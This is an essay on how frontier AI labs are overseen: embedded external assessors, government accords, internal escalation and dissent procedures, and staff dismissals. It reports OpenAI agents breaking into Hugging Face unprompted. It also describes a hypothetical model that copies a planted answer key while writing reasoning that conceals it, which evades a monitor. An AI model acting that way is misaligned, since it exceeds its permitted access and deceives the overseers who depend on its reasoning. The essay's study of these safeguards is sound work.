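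Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own commitments. This is the biggest gap in the assessments. Amodei's proposal would have had assessors check a lab's commitments, and they could then have asked who had approved the restart of training on 1 October and whether that person had followed the company's rules. The four organisations will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors detect that behaviour. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed after they worked with outside assessors also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

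OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Both points are fair, and the company let the assessors in voluntarily. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still gave METR much broader access.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, gives an independent view of good terms for embedded assessment. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. It also recommends covering at least how the lab monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. A six-week pilot is not continuous, but OpenAI's four assessments together touch on monitoring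 and alignment.

More access would not help much without enough people to use it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to analyze that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If six assessors have to cover an entire lab, they will also have to rely on AI agents, some of which may come from the company they are assessing.

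### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its first major findings under the new arrangement on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a trend Christiano had warned about.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also had access to the private version, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that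 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it reassured readers more than the company's own evidence justified. An ethics board that received only the public report could not have noticed this.

The report also shows how much evidence a lab can remove even without a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

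Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is hard to dismiss, since a detailed account of how a lab doubled its research speed would be useful to every other lab. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because they agree on how to read invoices. AI evaluators have no such agreement, and METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, which other scientists could help with only if they could see it.

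Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough of Anthropic to judge it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accounting firm would not normally let its auditors examine close friends. But few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work, and many of them have worked or studied together. METR could reduce the problem by keeping anyone with a close tie to the lab off its team there, but this would shrink the pool of candidates further.

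### Assessment without the power to decide

Under their published terms, none of these assessors can stop a release, but they can get information and, within limits, share it with the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

Suppose that, in its third week at OpenAI, Transluce finds a flaw in the company's test for deception. An unreleased model invented its sources in 5 of 200 long transcripts, and the test marked all 5 as honest. OpenAI plans to release the model in ten days. Transluce is not allowed to publish the result because the model is still internal. It can tell its contact at the company and then OpenAI's executives. If they do nothing, it can go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which its agreement also lets it approach directly.

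The committee can halt the release, which the assessors cannot do, and the assessors would give it evidence it might never have thought to ask for. Together they could supervise much better than either could alone. Transluce will also give the committee its full, unredacted findings, so the committee will know more than the public does. But the final report may arrive after the release, so the arrangement works only if Transluce warns the committee early and the committee can meet within days.

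If METR found the same fault at Anthropic, it could publish a report instead. The report would probably embarrass the company into answering, but it would take time to write, and Anthropic would have to check it for confidential material before publication. The chief executive could release the model in the meantime. To prevent that, METR would have to persuade someone with the power to stop the release, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer or a majority of the directors.

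It may be wise to keep assessment separate from the decision to release. An assessor who could block releases would face far more pressure from the lab, and might hesitate to report a small fault for fear of stopping a product. A lab could also make advice more effective without giving up the decision. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if misused. OpenAI changed parts of the method and published its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. If a lab had to act on every serious finding before a release or publish its reasons for not doing so, its chief executive could still overrule the assessors, but would have to explain why publicly.

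### Auditors at a government's request

Governments have started to ask for outside assessment too. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments partly as a way of keeping that pledge, according to ITPro.

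The White House set deadlines in December. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and until then an auditor can do little more than compare a company's conduct with its own promises. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could not be fined for hiring a friendly or unqualified auditor, though it would risk embarrassment.

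An auditor may also have other business with the company. The consultancy Accenture is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Tom's Hardware reports that each has also agreed to commit at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture knows how to run large audits, and its AI business Faculty has experience testing models. But a firm with a billion-dollar joint project has a lot to lose from a damning report, as the big accounting firms did when they sold consulting services to companies they audited.

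The European Union's rules are more demanding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any large-scale risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one accepted way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code normally requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own staff. The company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, it must also give some independent evaluators free access to look for problems.

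The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. An outside assessor working for the Commission would therefore report to a body with the power to block a model. That power might not stop a lab from using the same model internally in California, where it could still cause the kind of damage that Hugging Face suffered.

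### The case for public authority

Some critics of the new arrangements, including those cited by Tom's Hardware, think that only government regulation will do. They are concerned about conflicts of interest, but also about accountability. If Christiano's estimates are even roughly right, a decision to train a more powerful model puts billions of people at some risk of death or of losing control over their future. Those people did not choose the lab's directors, trustees or assessors, and cannot remove them. Most countries require permission from a publicly accountable authority for private decisions that put the public in serious danger, such as selling a new drug or building a nuclear power station. On this view, such an authority should also decide whether a lab may train a more powerful model, however good the lab's board and assessors are.

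Embedded assessors considerably weaken the objection that governments do not know enough to supervise AI labs, because knowledge and authority do not have to come from the same people. A regulator that pays civil service salaries has to compete for specialists with companies that can pay them millions, and a rule that takes three years to write may describe models that nobody uses any more. A poorly informed authority could approve a dangerous model because its paperwork was in order, or block a safe one that hospitals need. To reduce these risks, a government could require labs to admit qualified assessors, pay the assessors from a levy on the industry, and have them report to officials who can delay a release. Bank examiners already work roughly this way, except that they are the regulator's own staff.

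The other reply, that governments lack the will, is harder to answer. The American government could have sought a law with penalties, but it settled for an accord that the companies can leave. A government may want the most capable model for its own army or intelligence services, which gives it a reason to push the lab to move faster. It may also worry that if it restrains its own labs, another country's will overtake them, just as a lab worries about its rivals. Better assessors cannot give a government the will to act, but their published findings could make it harder for ministers to claim that they had no reason to act.

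## How a disagreement about safety is escalated

A lab's own testers and engineers will usually notice a fault before an outside assessor does, because they work there every day. Few of them can stop a release, but they can escalate, which means using a known procedure to take an unresolved disagreement to a person or body with more authority.

Suppose a tester thinks a model needs two more weeks of tests, and the tester's manager disagrees. The tester escalates the disagreement by asking the manager's boss to settle it. Accusing the manager of breaking a rule would be a complaint, asking someone to reconsider a decision the boss had already made would be an appeal, and telling a regulator or a journalist would be whistleblowing. In many disagreements about a model, nobody has done anything wrong. Two competent people have read the same results differently, and a complaint procedure, which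 is designed to find wrongdoing, will not settle which of them is right.

### Challenger and Columbia

Some of the best evidence on how engineers' objections get lost in an organisation comes from two space shuttle accidents, because public inquiries reconstructed both in detail.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared a freezing night would leave the seals too stiff to work. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. During it, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management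 hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The middle managers who heard the objection disagreed with it and did not pass it on.

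The engineers had also not shown how strong their evidence was. The argument that evening focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. With another day and a statistician's help, the engineers might well have won the argument.

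In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

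The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had expected the engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, although NASA's usual rule required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove it unsafe without the images. Mission managers also heard a summary that left out much of the engineers' uncertainty. A lab could repeat this mistake by asking a tester to prove that a model is dangerous while refusing the extra week of testing that might prove it.

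Challenger's engineers argued openly until their managers overruled them, so a right to take the objection higher might have saved the shuttle. It would have helped Rocha less, because he could already have written to his superiors but chose not to.

### What the labs offer in writing

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate routes for reporting misconduct and for raising "AI safety concerns", which include any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers staff to settle safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't resolve a concern, staff can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

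Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and, normally, an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and says only that Compliance will tell the person who raised the concern when its review is over. Compliance consults experts and may decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter. It may also pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The concern therefore does not have to reach the board, and the policy does not require a release to wait.

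OpenAI says that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and does not rule on whether the model is safe. That is a sensible job for people who are not AI researchers, and it could have helped in 1986, when the final decision-makers had not heard the engineers' advice. But the employee has no right to put their case to the decision-makers in person.

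The policy is also hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches of the framework. The newer policy counts intentional breaches as misconduct but lists all others as safety concerns, which get no formal investigation. A team that skipped a required test by mistake might therefore face less scrutiny than one that skipped it on purpose, although the model would be untested in both cases.

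Testers can use their right to a summary of a model's test results to find out whether a worrying result reached the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could change that right in the framework rewrite reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, considers OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that staff who disagree with the outcome have no stated way to appeal or to go directly to the board's safety committee. It adds that the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates for the person who raised a concern or quarterly reports to officers and directors, both of which California's law on frontier AI requires. Even with monthly updates,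 a lab could release the model in question before the first update was due.

Anthropic's published procedure covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first published version, staff could report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AIWI. The officer can hold up a launch that day, but may also have approved the disputed decision. For that reason, Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy promised a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct, along with regular updates to the board on substantial breaches. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that in February 2026 it added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

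A tester who thinks Anthropic followed its policy but still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The tester would probably take a disagreement about a model to the forum, but a suggestion there does not oblige anyone to delay a release.

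Google DeepMind reports stricter deadlines but has not published the policy that contains them. According to the lab's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), someone who raises a concern gets an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the lab misses a deadline, the person who raised the concern may go to its leadership or to an outside authority. A board member or committee can also receive reports. The lab told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed.

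The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) explains that the public can read only Google's general code of conduct, which sets out channels for concerns and bans retaliation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but names no recipient and sets no deadline. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives, so an employee there may not know who could delay a release.

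Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure under which all reports would ultimately reach its chief AI officer, among others. A warning would reach senior management quickly, but its recipients would include the executive in charge of the work being criticised.

### Why staff may stay silent

The labs do not publish how many concerns their staff raise or what happens to those concerns, so outsiders cannot tell how well these channels work. AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others more wary, whatever the reasons for it.

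People who had reported a problem internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws, according to research by Kohn and colleagues that AIWI cites. Using the official channel therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But most people try internal channels first. According to AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had begun with an internal report. If nearly everyone starts inside the company, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who reported internally, even if doing so is no riskier than the alternatives.

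Anonymity helps less than it seems to when the concern is technical. If only three people ran a test, their manager can guess which of them objected to its results. An anonymous tester also cannot easily answer questions about the data in a meeting.

### Procedures built for honest disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has a procedure for employees who think the agency reached the wrong technical conclusion, even if everyone followed the rules. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally, then files a written Differing Professional Opinion. A manager appoints a small panel of people who had no part in the decision, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel examines the evidence and reports to a senior official, who decides in writing. The employee can then appeal to the agency's leadership.

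Unlike OpenAI's Compliance team, which checks whether the right people made a decision, an NRC panel judges whether the decision was correct, but the process is slow. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about earthquake faults near the plant. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand the shaking those faults might cause. The NRC rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September. Peck got a detailed technical answer, but it took 14 months, and the plant kept running during that time.

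Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission seem to file only a handful of differing professional opinions a year, although the agency employs thousands of people. Ordinary discussion may settle most disputes before anyone files, or employees may not file because they fear for their careers.

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the investigation board criticised NASA for letting the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also waive its technical requirements. NASA has since given separate "technical authority" to engineering, safety and medical officials, who are not funded by the programmes they check. These officials must agree before a programme departs from the technical standards they oversee.

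NASA also wrote rules for formal dissent. Staff can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, the points they dispute and what each side recommends. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case orally and finish the paperwork later. A dissenter who loses can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.

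The joint statement would have helped at Challenger, because the officials who approved the launch would have read the objection in words the engineers had accepted. NASA prefers to resolve a dispute between a technical authority and a project manager before anyone acts on the decision, but the manager may "proceed at risk" with the disputed work after informing the next level up.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were not satisfied that foam would stay on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, but unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew who objected and why. The engineer and the safety officer recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July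 and returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin was right.

### Five days before a release

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is testing whether the reasoning a new model writes before its answer shows how it reached that answer. The evaluator leaves an answer key for 150 problems among the files, with deliberate mistakes in it. On 6 problems, the model gives the key's wrong answer and writes out a plausible calculation that never mentions the key. The lab's monitor reads this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so it could miss misbehaviour by a model that hides its real reasons. It is Thursday, and the team lead, who thinks the 6 answers are a quirk of an artificial test, wants to release the model on Tuesday.

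Under OpenAI's written policy, the evaluator would normally start by arguing with the team lead, which takes up most of Thursday. The evaluator requests the summary of test results, finds that it omits the 6 cases, and writes to Compliance that evening. On Friday Compliance needs an expert. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle such reports can consult the company's AI experts in confidence, but the people who know this model best probably work for the team lead. If a suitable expert is busy until Monday, the concern has to wait until then.

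Even a prompt review could end without anyone weighing the evidence again. If the team lead tells Compliance that the team has looked at the 6 cases and decided they do not matter, Compliance could reasonably conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the review. The evaluator could still email a member of the Safety Advisory Group, but has no right to an answer. Treating the case as misconduct would not help in time, since the 30-day update could arrive 25 days after the release.

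The same policy could also work well. Compliance might phone the chair of the Safety Advisory Group on Friday morning. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can fast-track its review of an urgent risk of severe harm, so it might recommend a week's delay by that evening. The chief executive could accept that or release the model anyway. If Compliance also alerted the board's safety committee, the committee could halt the release if its members could meet over the weekend. But the evaluator can't require anyone to take these steps.

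If the lab had copied NASA's procedure, the evaluator could declare a formal dissent on Thursday, and the team lead would no longer have the last word. By noon on Friday the two would have written one page setting out their positions. They agree on the 6 cases and on the monitor's dependence on written reasoning, but disagree about whether the model would hide its reasons in real work. The evaluator wants a week to find out, while the lead wants to release the model and watch it closely. That afternoon they would present the page to the lead's manager and to a technical authority, a head of evaluation whose budget does not depend on the release. The manager would have to answer in writing. If the manager sided with the lead, the evaluator could take the page to the chief executive on Monday.

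This procedure can stall too. A team lead who disputes every sentence of the joint page, or has no free time until Monday, can use up the remaining days, so the lab should let the evaluator file alone after a few hours. The manager could also choose to proceed at risk while the appeal continues. That might be reasonable for a model on the lab's own servers, which the lab can withdraw, but it would make the appeal almost pointless for a model that anyone can download and keep. The last appeal is to the chief executive, who may want the release as much as the team lead does. The lab could require the page to be sent to the board's safety committee at the same time, so that the committee can use its own power to stop the release.

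An NRC-style panel would take far too long to settle the disagreement over this launch. It would suit the wider question better, which is whether the lab should rely on written reasoning to monitor its models at all. That question will come up again with the next model.

At Google DeepMind, the evaluator might be able to cite the company's written threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this threshold when it understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. Six cases with a planted answer key probably would not prove that a model had reached the threshold. If further tests did, the evaluator could ask the lab to apply its own rule, which is easier than persuading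 a manager to be more cautious.

### Would formal dissent slow every release?

Developers can object that such procedures would delay every launch and invite obstruction. A lab that competes on speed cannot hold a hearing about every doubt, and an employee who wants AI development to slow down could file a dissent against each new model. Delay can also harm users if the new version fixes a security flaw. Labs already accept some delay for safety, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own reviews, but each extra step adds to it.

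A right to dissent obstructs releases much less than a veto does. In the earlier example of five reviewers who could each block a release, the panel stopped 41% of safe models. A dissenter can only make someone senior listen and reply. Suppose a lab releases 20 models and major updates a year, staff formally dissent from five of them, and each hearing delays the launch by two days. The delays total ten days a year, or fewer if the lab holds some hearings while launch preparations continue. The lab would lose more time only if a manager heard the case and decided that the model needed more work.

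If senior managers receive dozens of weak dissents, they may stop reading carefully and miss a strong one. To reduce this risk, a lab could require dissenters to sign their names, set out their evidence and say what result would change their minds. It could also refuse to reopen a dispute without new evidence, and let urgent security repairs go ahead before a dissent is heard. Requiring names would deter some frightened employees, so the lab would still need an anonymous channel.

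The record from NASA and the NRC gives more reason to worry about silence and delay than about obstruction, though obstruction is possible. Managers could also turn dissent into a formality by hearing every objection, recording it and going ahead regardless. To let outsiders check for this, a lab could publish each year how many dissents its staff filed, how long the answers took and how many releases changed as a result.

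## Open dissent, resignation and dismissal

An employee who has lost an argument through the official channels can accept the decision, argue publicly or resign. In 2026 more than a thousand people at frontier labs signed a public letter about the speed of AI development, one researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, and OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers. The labs also paused training, admitted outside assessors and withheld a model that year. The evidence that the dissent caused those decisions is much weaker than the timing suggests.

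### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, arguing or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so more likely to speak up.

Hirschman noticed that complaints can weaken when it is easy to leave, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go and would have complained most effectively. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries, leaving its managers with fewer complaints and less reason to improve. But being able to leave also gives a complaint its force, since a manager has little to fear from someone who can't.

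AI researchers can leave easily because rival labs compete to hire them at very high pay, so a lab is likely to lose its most worried staff first. Suppose 22 of a lab's 40 safety researchers want to delay a model and 18 do not. If the ten most worried take jobs elsewhere, their departure alone turns a majority for delay into an 18 to 12 majority for release.

Because researchers can leave easily, those who stay could also have power if they threaten to leave together. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to quit and the board took Altman back. However, they used the threat to restore a chief executive, not to delay a model.

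A researcher who resigns because a model might cause a catastrophe would still have to live through it, whereas a railway customer can escape bad service by switching to a lorry. Hirschman thought that people in an organisation with such wide effects might reasonably stay to stop it from getting worse. Leaving can also create a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built a company that now competes with it to produce the most capable model.

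### Two earlier departures

Timnit Gebru, who jointly led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a leaving date. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but Gebru did not get her job back. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models.

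Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that the company put products before safety, at a time when its exit agreements restricted criticism by former staff. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. OpenAI thus lost an informed critic to a rival, much as Hirschman would have predicted. Less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee. He may have hastened that decision, but the company did not say so.

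### A letter that chief executives could sign

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone at the company telling them to. Hundreds of AI agents worked together on the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Two employees had apparently warned OpenAI's executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this account, and members of Congress repeated it in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.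 OpenAI built those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, but the result suggests that the two employees had found a fault worth fixing.

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up so much that no one could understand or control the results. Since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet.

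The letter had 1,171 signatures at first and nearly 1,400 by the autumn, 394 of them from OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Leike and senior figures at Google DeepMind also signed.

Many people signed the letter, but their views differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, valued the letter mainly for showing everyone how widely others shared the concern. That could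 matter a good deal inside a company, where employees are less likely to object in a meeting if they believe nobody else is worried.

The letter was a mild act of dissent. Its signatories addressed their request to the government, and an Anthropic employee risked little by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praised the drafting because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. But such a letter can't show what its signatories would do if their own lab refused to slow down.

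### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because he considered it more cautious.

According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon also told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role. He decided against it because even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in late August, shook him, and he resigned days later.

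In his resignation post, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but kept racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger was worried about future systems and considered the risk from current models relatively low.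 Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people were more concerned.

Coxon's view was already familiar inside the companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Staff at several labs urged their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

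On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed admitting outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement that might include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. In 2023 he had not thought a slowdown made much sense because, as Sharma (2026) explains in *From AI race to AI brakes*, he considered the models of that time too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Altman and Musk agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis also supported it.

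None of these executives promised to stop training models. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which committed it to little unless they slowed down too. On 28 August the company had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first. The labs also feared that agreeing to pause together might break competition law.

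### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing".

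All three wanted to preserve researchers' ability to read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Some new designs could let models do more of that reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used such a technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

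Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

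| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared | The same comment about Signal |
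| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied leaking to The Information and argued that OpenAI was punishing conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier. They asked the company to admit outside assessors as promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

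OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company also told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

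Neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information, who received it or which rule each person broke, and the researchers say they never got a written explanation. Their account is more detailed than OpenAI's, and much of it could be checked. Wang's request to lose access to the inbox should have left a record with the IT department, and there should also be a record of Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt. But the researchers have not published those records, and may have lost access to them when they lost their jobs. The disappearing messages might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak calls using disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but an investigator looking for a leak could easily see it as concealment.

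At least three explanations fit the public facts. The researchers may have committed a serious breach that OpenAI can't describe without revealing secrets or inviting a lawsuit. OpenAI may have used minor breaches as a pretext to remove critics, as the researchers believe. Or anxious investigators may have applied strict rules to informal habits that managers had tolerated during a hurried summer. Balesni later said part of him hoped for something like the third explanation, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

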